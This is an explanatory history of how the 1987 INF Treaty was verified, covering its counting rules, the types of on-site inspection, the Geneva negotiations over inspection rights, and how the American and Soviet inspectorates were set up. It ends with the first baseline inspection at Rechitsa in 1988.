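# Verifying the INF Treaty: on-site inspection and continuous portal monitoring

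## What the treaty banned and what had to be checked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never to have such missiles again. President Ronald Reagan and General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. Over the next three years the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, counts 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones.

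The right to inspect lasted thirteen years and ended on 31 May 2001, but the treaty had no expiry date. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *INF Treaty*, the two sides kept monitoring each other by satellite until 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew and the treaty ended. The United States had formally accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own.

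### The missiles

The dispute behind the treaty began in 1977, when the Soviet Union started to deploy the SS-20, a two-stage, road-mobile ballistic missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding both to seek negotiations and to station new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983. The plan called for 108 Pershing IIs, which were mobile ballistic missiles to be based in West Germany, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft with a warhead, to be based in five countries. Brookings (2016), in a history by officials who had worked on the negotiations, suggests that Soviet leaders may have thought the Pershing II could reach Moscow and destroy their command in a sudden strike.

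The Soviet Union therefore gave up more than two missiles for every American one. Both sides had agreed to go to zero, so each destroyed every missile the treaty covered. Brookings concludes that Soviet leaders preferred to lose their whole force rather than face the American missiles and legitimise them in a treaty.

The ban covered more than these three weapons. The treaty text, in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987), required the two sides to eliminate intermediate-range missiles (more than 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometres) within three years and shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometres) within eighteen months. It lists the existing types by name, among them the older Soviet SS-4 and SS-5, the shorter-range SS-12 and SS-23, and the American Pershing IA. Soviet critics later complained, as NTI records, that the SS-23 had never flown as far as 500 kilometres in tests,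 but its test record made no difference because the treaty listed it by name. The treaty defined the range of an unlisted ballistic missile as the longest distance it had flown in tests, and the range of a cruise missile as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out.

Missiles launched from ships, submarines and aircraft remained legal. On land, the ban covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, so inspectors were spared the hard task of determining which kind of warhead a missile carried. They did not count warheads either. Each side kept its nuclear warheads, removing them before sending missiles for destruction, and could adapt them for weapons outside the treaty, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out.

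### What counted as a missile

Inspectors can count missiles only if both sides agree on what one missile is, and the definition isn't obvious. A large ballistic missile consists of stages, which are sections stacked end to end, each with its own rocket motor, that drop away in turn as their fuel runs out. A crew can separate the stages and store them in different buildings. The Soviet army also shipped, stored and fired the SS-20 in a sealed tube called a launch canister, so an observer saw only the tube. The launcher is a separate object, either a fixed installation or, for mobile missiles, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires the missile. A launcher can outlast many missiles, and the treaty required both sides to destroy launchers too.

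Article VII settled the matter with counting rules:

- Where a missile travelled or sat in storage as separate stages, its longest stage counted as a whole missile.
- Where it did not, an assembled missile counted as one, and so did a launch canister of the banned kind, unless its owner proved to the other side's satisfaction that no missile was inside.
- For a cruise missile, the airframe alone counted.

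A disassembled missile therefore still counted. The canister rule also put the burden of proof on the inspected party. If inspectors found a closed SS-20 tube, they did not have to show that it contained a missile.

### Why satellites were not enough

Earlier Soviet-American nuclear arms agreements, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, relied on "national technical means", a state's own remote monitoring, chiefly by satellite. The INF Treaty kept this method. Article XII forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide things from them, although it allowed ordinary cover, such as weather shelters, inside the areas where missiles were deployed. To make satellite monitoring easier, it also let either side name a base for road-mobile missiles whose range was too long to fall under the ban. Each side could do this up to six times a year,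 for at most three years. The missiles' owner then had six hours to open the garage roofs and bring the missiles out on their launchers, and had to leave them on view until twelve hours after the request.

These measures were not enough to verify the treaty. Brookings attributes the difficulty to the weapons, which were smaller and more mobile than those in SALT, and to the new requirement to verify destruction. A satellite can photograph a shed but not what is inside it. If an SS-20 regiment drove away, a photograph could show that its base looked deserted, but not where the missiles went or whether anyone destroyed them.

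In the Memorandum of Understanding, the treaty's data annex, each side declared its missiles, launchers and sites as of 1 November 1987, with technical data and site diagrams, and promised to update the data every six months. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate for approval, describes this database as the baseline for judging all other observations. Much of INF verification consisted of comparing the declared data with observations by inspectors or satellites.

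### Four questions and five kinds of inspection

Each side had to check whether the other had declared its inventory accurately, destroyed it, kept its old bases empty, and stopped production. The treaty provided five types of on-site inspection, in which one side's officials visited the other side's facilities, and these matched the four tasks fairly closely.

| Question | Type of inspection | What inspectors did | When |
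|---|---|---|---|
| Is the declared inventory true? | Baseline | Counted missiles, launchers and equipment at declared sites and compared them with the data | 1 July to 29 August 1988 |
| Has its owner destroyed it? | Elimination | Watched the burning, crushing, cutting or launching of missiles and confirmed the result | July 1988 to May 1991 |
| Do the old bases stay empty? | Closeout | Confirmed that missiles and their special structures had gone and related activity had stopped | Within 60 days of a site's scheduled closure |
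| Do the old bases stay empty? | Short-notice | Returned to a current or former missile site, naming it only after arrival in the country | Until May 2001; 20 a year at first, later 15, then 10 |
| Has production stopped? | Continuous portal monitoring | Lived beside one plant in each country and checked what came out of its gates | July 1988 to May 2001 |

Short-notice inspections also tested the inventory during the first three years, when a team could arrive at a base that still held missiles and check the current count. A closeout inspection established that a base was empty on one day, and the threat of a short-notice inspection discouraged the owner from filling it again. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie gives an example from his time as head of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the US Defense Department set up to do this work. A former missile base in Czechoslovakia was reportedly to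 become a sanatorium, and American inspectors kept the right to return there.

Production had to be checked differently, because the plant at Votkinsk in the Urals that had assembled the SS-20 was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that looked much like it. Inspectors who visited only occasionally could not know what had left the factory between visits. American inspectors therefore lived outside the plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II motors.

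Inspectors of every type collected facts, and governments judged whether a party was complying. Lajoie's teams sent their findings to Washington, and Richter notes that neither inspectors nor their escorts had authority to judge compliance themselves. Inspectors could also go only to places on the agreed list, so the treaty did not, as Lajoie stressed, create an "anyplace, anytime" regime. Satellites and other intelligence had to find any missile hidden elsewhere.

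### Why zero is easier to check than a ceiling

NTI describes the INF Treaty as the first to reduce nuclear arms rather than set a ceiling on them. Its complete ban on intermediate-range missiles had large consequences for verification. At their meeting in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev had instead agreed that each side could keep intermediate-range missiles carrying a total of 100 warheads, none of them in Europe. That would have allowed the Soviet Union 33 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each.

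Suppose that agreement had become the treaty, and that an American satellite had then photographed an SS-20 on a road in Siberia. The picture would have shown nothing about compliance. To prove a violation, American analysts would have had to establish that 33 others existed elsewhere at the same moment, and that they had not counted the same mobile missile twice. Under the treaty as signed, the corresponding photograph from June 1991 onwards would have been enough by itself. One banned missile, seen anywhere after the deadline, was a violation. (The exception was a handful of disabled missiles that each side could keep on display.)

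A ceiling also leaves lawful activity that can hide cheating. A permitted force of 33 missiles needs trained crews, spare parts, a repair shop and probably test flights, any of which could also support a few extra missiles. The INF Treaty banned production and flight-testing from the first day and required training, repair and storage to cease at each site before it could close. After that, a crew practising with an SS-20 launcher would be evidence of a violation even if nobody found the missile.

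The negotiators managed to get some of this advantage before the deadline as well. Until the missiles were gone, Article VIII confined them to declared areas and facilities, or to journeys between them. A journey could last no more than 25 days, and the owner had to report its route and dates within 48 hours of its end. The White House told the Senate that an intermediate-range missile in any other location "would be a violation of the Treaty". If a satellite detected a moving missile, analysts could wait for the report and check whether it accounted for the sighting.

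The total ban did not make a hidden missile easier to find. A single sighting can prove more under a ban, but someone still has to see the missile and recognise it. Small numbers also matter more, because five extra missiles may change little when added to a large legal force but are the only missiles of their kind if the other side has none. It is harder to judge how well the inspections coped with that problem than whether zero was the right number.

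### The precedent from Stockholm

When the INF Treaty entered into force, the Soviet Union had been subject to compulsory foreign inspection of its conventional forces for only seventeen months. Those inspections began under the Stockholm Document, which 35 states (the United States, Canada and nearly all of Europe) had agreed to make military exercises less alarming to neighbouring countries. The document is dated 19 September 1986, but the delegates had stopped the conference clock and finished three days later. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986), a deal began to look possible only in late summer, when Moscow signalled that it would accept on-site inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had never before granted a foreign power an automatic right to inspect conventional forces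 deep inside its territory.

States had to announce exercises of 13,000 troops or more at least 42 days ahead and invite observers to most exercises of 17,000 or more. The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) also let a state that suspected an unannounced exercise name an area and demand to inspect it. The host had to answer within 24 hours and could not refuse or delay the inspection by disputing the reasons for it. Up to four inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and survey the area, from the ground or the air, for up to 48 hours.

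No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. In an attached statement, the participants pledged not to use their alliances to get round the system, apparently to stop friendly states from using up each other's quotas. States could keep inspectors out of military installations, vehicles and aircraft. *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, from the official American history of the INF inspections, reports five such inspections in 1987, the first year, one of them by the United States.

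The Stockholm inspections, in which four officers looked for troops in open country, taught inspectors little about how to measure a rocket stage or watch a factory gate. INF inspectors would visit missile bases in teams of up to ten and enter places that the Stockholm rules had kept closed. But Stockholm inspectors could go to a place they found suspicious within the agreed zone even if the host had declared nothing there, a right the INF Treaty did not give its inspectors.

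## Negotiating the right to inspect

In November 1983, the month Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks, three analysts at the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation completed a study of on-site inspection for the Defense Nuclear Agency, a research arm of the Pentagon. The American draft treaty at the time would only have frozen the numbers of shorter-range SS-12 and SS-23 missiles, and the agency wanted to know how much human inspectors could help satellites check the freeze. Baker, Hart and Doherty concluded in *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* that inspectors could supplement satellites but not replace them, because their access would always depend on the cooperation of the inspected country.

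### Three decades of refusal

American governments had been asking for inspection since 1946, when the Truman administration proposed that an international agency should control, license or inspect nearly all atomic energy work. The Soviet Union rejected that plan and most of the proposals that followed. One exception was the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which lets its members inspect each other's stations. In talks on a nuclear test ban, the Americans at first wanted up to 20 visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors. By January 1963 they had come down to seven, but the Soviets would not go above three. The Soviets argued that inspections gave cover to spies and that asking for one amounted to an official accusation of cheating. Kennedy and Khrushchev settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could check from a distance.

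The United States did not always want its demands for inspection met. During the first SALT talks, the Nixon White House proposed to ban missiles with multiple warheads on condition that inspectors could verify the ban on site. The Soviet Union refused. Baker and colleagues concluded that, whatever the motive, the condition eased domestic pressure for a ban with little risk that the United States would have to accept one. A demand for inspection places no burden on the side making it until the other side agrees, as the Soviet Union did in 1987.

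### The regime proposed in 1983

Baker and colleagues designed their regime around sites listed in the treaty. Each side would have an annual quota of visits that the other could not refuse. They reasoned that if a government had to justify each visit, every request would look like an accusation and leaders would hesitate to make one. Most visits would be routine, and planners could choose the sites by random sampling. They would reserve some visits for places where satellite images had shown something odd.

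The study looked closely at the hours before a team reached the site. Inspectors could wait to name their destination until they had landed at an agreed airport, leaving the host less time to clear the site. The missile unit there could then be required to stop its normal work until the inspection ended, which would give the host a reason not to delay. The analysts still expected delays, and listed possible excuses such as bad flying weather or a washed-out bridge. Cameras were another difficulty because they could be used for spying. One solution was to give both sides a copy of every photograph.

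None of this would help with a missile hidden at an unlisted site, where the United States would depend entirely on its satellites and other intelligence. An ideal regime would therefore let inspectors into any building that could store a missile, but Baker and colleagues doubted that Washington would ever grant the Soviets the same access. They also doubted that inspectors would catch a deliberate violation even at a listed site, because a government with an illegal missile there would find some way to delay the team until it had removed the missile.

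They then applied the same rules to the American side, using the Pershing IA units in West Germany as their case. In the most intrusive version, Soviet inspectors would account for every missile in a battalion by visiting its barracks, its missile garrison, the alert site where crews stood ready to fire, and its training areas. Repairs, countdown drills and battery movements would stop while the inspectors were there. Crews would regard the interruption as "an annoying nuisance". With a day's warning, however, a battery could postpone its move to another site by a day or two without much harm, and over a year the effect on readiness "would appear to be marginal". The risk of spying was also tolerable, because anyone could already watch the alert site from public trails along its perimeter, and inspectors would not see the sensitive technology inside the warheads and guidance systems.

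Those reassuring estimates applied to missile bases, but not to the aircraft factories or weapons laboratories that Soviet inspectors might also enter under Washington's 1987 proposal.

### The Soviet acceptance

American negotiators presented a new draft treaty in Geneva on 4 March 1987. That month they also proposed inspections at "any time and place", which would have included undeclared suspect sites. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting. On 14 April, in Moscow, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more extensive verification than the United States was prepared to accept.

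Soviet military thinking partly explains the change. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace it to General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972, which found that nuclear weapons would leave a battlefield too radioactive for the Soviet army to advance across. Gorbachev was also convinced that the arms race was ruining the economy. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev saw no risk in ending it, because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. This belief gave Gorbachev less reason to fear foreign inspectors at Soviet missile bases.

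On 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to make a major new offer if he wanted any agreement before Reagan left office. The next day the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, stopped insisting that an INF agreement wait for agreements on strategic weapons and missile defence.

Maynard Glitman, who led the American delegation, doubted that the Soviets would have carried out some of their offers on inspection. In an oral history interview published in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), he recalled that they adopted positions that looked more open than the American ones in order to score propaganda points. The National Security Archive reads the documents as evidence that the Soviets were truly willing. The Soviet Union had accepted compulsory inspection at Stockholm the previous September, and it did open its missile bases in 1988, so it was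 generally willing to admit inspectors. It is unknown whether it would have admitted them to undeclared sites, because Washington withdrew the proposal first.

### The American retreat

American officials struggled with their own inspection proposals. Glitman described a cycle of nightmares and dreams, in which an official would imagine a way to cheat, devise an inspection to prevent it, and think of a way around that inspection the next day. Any tougher inspection would also apply to the United States. Colonel Bob Linhard of the National Security Council staff called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal. ADST records that, under the American proposal, Soviet inspectors could have demanded entry to the Kellogg's factory to check whether anyone was building missiles there, and the United States would have had to let them in.

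On 24 August 1987 the administration changed its position. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), published four days later by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, describes the new terms. Short-notice inspections would cover only a handful of declared sites chosen in advance, none of them in Europe, and would continue for five to ten years after the missiles were gone. The administration also dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of plants and storage sites. The Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov welcomed the shift and, Time reported, said that diplomats in Geneva could now solve the remaining problems.

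This was a bigger retreat than the final treaty required. According to Brookings, the American delegation presented a detailed inspection protocol in September, and verification took up much of the autumn's work. By December the two sides had agreed on short-notice inspections at all declared missile bases, including those in Europe. They had also restored continuous monitoring at one plant in each country, but not the right to visit undeclared sites. The monitoring had become more urgent after the late disclosure that the SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had practically the same first stage.

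Several considerations counted against a right to search anywhere. In *Beware the Trojan Horse of INF 'Inspections'*, a May 1988 newspaper commentary, Graybeal and Krepon noted that administration officials had told the Senate plainly that the United States still had secrets to keep. Private companies also had rights, and Dewey mentioned worries that inspections might breach the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Searches might also have extended to allied countries that were not parties to the treaty. According to Dewey, the American position before 24 August had not specifically excluded such inspections there.

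The administration also came to think that the visits would achieve little. According to Graybeal and Krepon, it acknowledged that it could not determine the size of the Soviet inventory and that the Soviets could hide missiles from inspectors. In late July, Gorbachev had accepted a worldwide ban instead of a ceiling of 100 warheads, which left fewer legal activities that could sustain a hidden force.

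The global ban came only a month before the American change of position and made the retreat easier to defend, but it is less convincing as the cause. The cereal factory would have been just as awkward under a ceiling, and inspectors were no less likely to miss hidden missiles in March than in August. The difference by August was that Moscow had agreed, which made Soviet inspectors in American factories a practical possibility. Baker and colleagues had predicted in 1983 that American officials would not accept such inspectors.

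### How the treaty divided access from secrecy

The inspection protocol was the longest and most complicated part of the treaty. It gave inspectors considerable power inside a declared site and almost none outside it. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, counts 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones open to inspection. In the first year the two countries could together carry out more than 340 inspections. By comparison, the test-ban talks of 1963 had stalled over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven.

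The main provisions, most of them set out by Richter, each joined a right for the inspectors to a protection for the host.

| Subject | What inspectors could do | What the host kept |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Visit listed missile bases and support sites | All unlisted places, and the interior of missile plants |
| People | Send 10 inspectors on most visits, 20 to watch eliminations and up to 30 to live at a plant | A say over the list of up to 200 inspectors, and escorts throughout |
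| Equipment | Bring measuring tools, scales, radiation detectors and cameras | The right to examine the equipment on arrival and to take all photographs itself |
| Search | Look into any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item | Closed launch canisters, which inspectors could view and measure from outside |
| Frequency | Make short-notice visits, up to the annual quota | Only one such visit at a time, normally of no more than 24 hours |
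| Findings | Record facts and unresolved questions in a joint report | Its own comments in the report, and confidentiality |

Several of these arrangements resemble the 1983 proposals. Inspectors named the site after landing, and each side received a copy of every photograph. The idea that a whole unit should stop work became a narrower rule. Within an hour of learning the destination, the host had to stop missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving the site.

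The rule on searching containers caused one of the last disputes in Geneva. If inspectors could open any container large enough to hold a banned item, then the smaller the item, the more containers they could open. The Soviets wanted access to any container that could hold the smallest stage of a Pershing II. Glitman asked for the same right for containers that could hold the smallest stage of an SS-20. His counterpart, Alexei Obukhov, objected that the Soviet army never took SS-20s apart. Glitman responded by pointing to the Soviet data in the Memorandum of Understanding, which listed the stages and their dimensions.

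The Americans had little to gain in practice. Glitman told ADST that they could already open containers big enough for a Soviet cruise missile, which was smaller than the smallest SS-20 stage. But he expected trouble in Congress if the Soviets could look for the smallest Pershing stage and the Americans had no matching right for the SS-20. He finally walked out of the meeting. Obukhov followed him, and the two men settled the matter quickly once Obukhov understood that the Americans wanted the treaty to state an equal right.

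Such details accumulated towards the end. Rowny, a retired general who advised Reagan on arms control, recalled 36 unresolved issues in late October. Glitman at one stage reported 120 passages still in brackets, which usually marked disputed wording, although a single compromise could remove ten of them. Shultz had to fly to Geneva at Thanksgiving to deal with points that, in Glitman's view, would have seemed minor a few months earlier. The negotiators had chosen an inspection period of thirteen years because experts thought the missiles would be obsolete by then, and a State Department official telephoned Glitman at four in the morning to complain that changes in the text might let the inspections end sooner.

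### The agreement with the host countries

The treaty had only two parties, but many of the American missiles were in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, West Germany and the United Kingdom. The United States could not by itself give Soviet inspectors the right to enter those countries and visit bases there. On 11 December 1987, three days after the treaty was signed in Washington, Shultz and ministers from the five countries signed a separate Basing Countries Agreement in Brussels. Each of the five then exchanged diplomatic notes with Moscow to authorise inspections on its territory. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which had Soviet missiles on their soil, did the same with Washington. Brookings says these arrangements were completed in early 1988.

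The agreement left the United States responsible for carrying out the treaty and, as Richter explains, gave the hosts no rights or obligations under the treaty itself. But it required them to staff a communications post around the clock, approve the flight plan of an incoming Soviet aircraft within 90 minutes, issue visas within 25 days of receiving the first lists of inspectors, and keep escorts available at short notice. After the inspectors named a site, the host's police and armed forces had to help get them there within nine hours. Armed forces and ministries set up new units to handle these duties.

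In return, the host countries kept control over inspections on their territory. They chose the airports of entry and the roads that inspectors used, could reject individual inspectors in certain circumstances, and could send their own officers with the American escorts. The United States had to pass on Soviet inspection requests as soon as they arrived and brief the host country afterwards if asked.

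Soviet inspectors gained access to American missile sites in allied countries, but not to the allies' own missiles. West Germany had promised in August 1987 to give up its Pershing IAs, and later destroyed them without INF inspectors present. The Warsaw Pact states that owned SS-23s or similar missiles also disposed of them outside the inspection system.

### Too little inspection, or too much

Dewey thought the revised American position was too weak for an opponent with a record of cheating. The paper's chief example was a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States regarded as a violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American intelligence had taken about 18 months to notice it. An SS-20 was 56 feet long and would fit into a tunnel or a moderately sized building. Visits to declared bases would not settle doubts about how many SS-20s there were or where they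 were kept. In 1986 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had described 36 SS-20 launchers as "currently unlocated", and estimates of how many missiles were available for each launcher varied widely.

Dewey therefore wanted prompt access to any building that the United States suspected, while conceding that even this might not give enough confidence.

Graybeal and Krepon replied that inspections of suspect sites would hurt the United States more than they helped. Graybeal had been the American commissioner on the body that handled SALT compliance disputes, and Krepon worked at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute. They expected Soviet officials to use America's openness to pick its most sensitive installations for inspection, while American inspectors would get no comparable information. They also argued that no government would hand over incriminating evidence during a visit. The only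 benefit they saw was publicity if the Soviets refused an inspection, which the Soviets could weaken by demanding inspections of their own.

This is a strong argument against expecting such visits to find missiles, but it has less bearing on whether they would deter cheating. Baker and colleagues had argued that even randomly chosen visits would make cheating riskier wherever inspectors could go, and a right to visit undeclared sites would have extended some of that risk to the whole country.

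Thomas Halsted, a former official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, objected instead that the treaty already relied too heavily on inspection. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, published as the Senate hearings opened in January 1988, he asked what would happen when satellites raised a suspicion and inspectors found nothing. Washington might be reassured, or it might conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence. Inspections would be most convincing when Americans already believed the Soviets were complying. He thought the better safeguard was that Moscow had no reason to cheat. Reagan had abandoned the SALT II limits, so the Soviet Union could openly build more SS-25s, which could hit every target the SS-20 had covered.

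Graybeal and Krepon shared much of this scepticism but defended inspections at missile plants. A government that cannot use its existing plants has to build and store missiles in secret, which costs more and leaves its generals less sure that the weapons will work. Halsted's point about motive also depended on circumstances that both governments were trying to change. Gorbachev hoped to sign a treaty in 1988 that would halve strategic weapons. A limit on missiles such as the SS-25 would have made it harder for the Soviet Union to replace its SS-20s, so hidden SS-20s would have been more valuable.

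## Setting up an inspectorate and confirming the declared inventory

When Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987, the United States had nobody to carry out its inspections. A few weeks earlier his national security adviser, Colin Powell, had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a small task force to design an inspectorate. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a large part in the work but had only 188 employees, compared with more than three million at the Defense Department. The military service chiefs were uneasy about Soviet inspectors on their bases. The task force recommended placing the inspectorate in the Defense Department, over objections from the State Department and the arms control agency.

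The administration then divided the work. According to the official American history, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department would exchange messages with Moscow, and the new body would inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors. Other agencies would analyse the findings, and the President and his senior advisers would decide whether the Soviet Union was complying.

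### From an empty office to twenty teams

The Defense Department established the On-Site Inspection Agency on 26 January 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists, planners expected it to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. Its first staff, 40 military personnel and two civilians, reported on 8 February to a large vacant office in the Coast Guard's headquarters in Washington. Some experts thought the treaty might enter into force on 1 April, which would have allowed inspections to begin on 1 May, less than 90 days after the staff arrived. The Senate took longer to approve the treaty, so the agency had until July to prepare.

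The director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had been the army attaché in Moscow. He interviewed and chose every team chief himself, because he did not expect to have time for thorough training or detailed guidance. "If I picked good people, I could just rely on their judgment," he recalled in the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*. Most of the first twenty chiefs had at least fifteen years' service and spoke Russian. By mid-March the agency had found 50 escorts and 200 inspectors, the most the treaty allowed it to list. It was still badly short of support staff, and 60- to 70-hour weeks were normal that spring.

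The 200 inspectors formed twenty teams of ten. Lajoie described a typical team as having a lieutenant colonel or navy commander in charge, a civilian deputy who usually knew the Soviet Union, two military linguists, and a mix of missile crew members, technical specialists and analysts. The crew members came from American Pershing and cruise missile units being disbanded under the treaty, so they knew from experience how a missile unit worked. Lajoie adjusted the mix to the site, with more SS-20 specialists for an SS-20 base.

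Flying every team from Washington would have risked missing the treaty's deadlines, so the agency set up staging posts at two American air bases, Rhein-Main in Frankfurt and Yokota in Japan. Teams from Frankfurt entered the Soviet Union through Moscow, while those from Yokota landed at Ulan-Ude, the entry point east of Lake Baikal for the 33 sites in Siberia and the Far East. After an inspection, a team could return to its staging post, report, and leave for another inspection without crossing an ocean. The Air Force flew the teams in because leasing commercial aircraft would have cost more than $50 million a year.

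### Technical talks and mock inspections

The negotiators in Geneva had deliberately left many practical matters out of the treaty, such as aircraft call signs, visas and the wording of routine messages. Lajoie and his Soviet counterpart, Major General Vladimir Medvedev, led delegations that met for about a week at a time, in Moscow in March, Washington in April and Vienna in May. They settled more than a hundred points, such as that inspectors could carry a notebook, a torch and a hand-held compass, and that both sides would use the same kinds of measuring and photographic equipment.

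The disagreements over the treaty's meaning went to Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. On 12 May the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes and signed an "agreed minute" on the disputed points. The Senate had put off its final debate until it had these documents. It then required Reagan to obtain Soviet agreement that the documents had the same force as the treaty, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

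The detailed inspection procedures had a weaker status. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides agreed in the summer of 1988 to apply them "provisionally" and did not sign a full Memorandum of Agreement until December 1989. By then inspectors had been using them for almost eighteen months.

The agency rehearsed inspections at all 31 American sites, starting on 7 April at Greenham Common, a cruise missile base in England. Two of Lajoie's senior officers had advised him to wait because several team members were unavailable and the armed services were not ready. Lajoie refused because the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks. Mock inspectors spoke only Russian and worked from the real site diagrams, while escorts accompanied them as they would a Soviet team. The exercises also involved several thousand people who ran the missile sites. Robert Yablonski, one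 of the escort chiefs, thought it was in the country's interest to make its mistakes during the rehearsals. He also noticed that the agency owned almost nothing and had to persuade bases, airlift units and security officers to do what the treaty required.

In June the Pentagon staged another rehearsal for American and Soviet journalists at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* reports that a Soviet reporter asked where the nuclear warheads were. The colonel in charge of the Pershing programme replied that the treaty did not cover warheads and that he had no duty to discuss them.

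### Medvedev's organisation in Moscow

The Soviet Union gave the whole job to its new Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. In September 1987 it had agreed with the United States to open a center in each capital, linked by satellite, to exchange notices of missile launches and other information that might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had first proposed the idea. The INF Treaty soon gave the centers far more to do, with more than three dozen standard messages on subjects ranging from lists of inspectors to the movement of missiles.

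The American centre, with a staff of 17 in the State Department, handled only communications. Medvedev's centre in the Soviet Ministry of Defence also conducted inspections and escorted American inspectors. Medvedev considered this the better structure for carrying out the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. It had fewer offices to coordinate. The American arrangement gave diplomats control of the official messages, which mattered to the State Department because it had just lost the argument over the inspectorate.

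Medvedev told the Soviet army newspaper that his inspectors were mainly senior missile-force officers, with some younger translators, and averaged a little over 40 years old. He had to assign more of his staff to escort work than Lajoie did, because the Americans had about four times as many sites to visit. On the day Lajoie gave his account, 87 Americans were in the Soviet Union and 41 Soviet inspectors were at American bases. The Soviet side had held its own mock inspections, repaired temporary living quarters at many missile sites and put up new buildings for the Americans at six places where missiles were to be destroyed.

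### One inspection, from notice to signature

The first American team went to Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in Byelorussia (now Belarus). Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley of the Marine Corps led it, and Lajoie was a member.

Sixteen hours before the team was due in Moscow, the American risk reduction centre sent the Soviet one a message. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*, the message gave the arrival time, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and the time at which Kelley would name the site, but not the site itself. Richter adds that the host had an hour to acknowledge such a message.

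The team landed at Sheremetyevo airport on the morning of 1 July 1988. Colonel Ivan Abrosimov's escorts met the team there and stayed with it until it left the country. The escorts could impound any equipment that had no use in the inspection. Equipment left at the airport between visits went into a secure store that neither side could open alone.

Kelley had to wait at least four hours after landing before naming his destination. For a baseline inspection, he could have waited up to 48 hours. He told Abrosimov that he wanted to see Rechitsa. The treaty gave the Soviets nine hours to get him there, and they met the deadline, taking him by plane and bus.

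At the base, the Soviet commander gave a briefing, which the protocol limited to an hour. He explained the safety rules, stated how many missiles, launchers and other treaty items were present, and handed over a diagram showing where each one was. The inspectors therefore had an exact claim to test when they began the inspection at 4:01 a.m. local time.

The inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, let a team split into groups of two or more and post people at the gates. No vehicle able to carry a missile could leave until an inspector had checked it. Before entering a building, inspectors could also watch any exit wide enough for a missile. This prevented the host from moving a missile between buildings ahead of the search.

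Inspectors could look into any space large enough to hold a listed item, unless the host showed that the entrance was too small for one. If the host declared that a large container held no missile, they could look inside or weigh it. If the host declared that it held a banned missile, they could only measure the outside to check that it was too small to hold two. The missile already counted against the declared total, so the inspectors had little need to see it.

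The American inspectors used simple tools. Each had two measuring tapes, a plumb line, a torch, a compass, a roll of tamper-evident seals and a pi tape, which wraps round a cylinder and gives its diameter directly. The team shared four heavy-duty scales, two Polaroid cameras and a radiation detector. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* calls this a "low" technology approach and notes that the inspectors had to carry all the equipment by hand. They needed little more, because most of the objects they were checking were the size of a lorry. One inspector and one escort signed each measurement as soon as the team had taken it.

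Kelley could have stayed for 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts had agreed, but he ended the inspection after about eight. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he then prepared a report in English and Russian listing the missiles, stages, launchers and support equipment that the team had counted. The protocol allowed four hours for this paperwork. Kelley and Abrosimov each signed two copies, one for each government. The team returned to Moscow the same day and then to Frankfurt to prepare for its next site.

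### When something did not match

A building that did not match its description in the treaty documents was an "ambiguity", a term the treaty used but never defined. An inspector who found one first had to ask the escorts for an explanation, and they had to provide whatever clarification was needed while the team was still there. They might resolve the matter by unlocking a door or producing a measurement.

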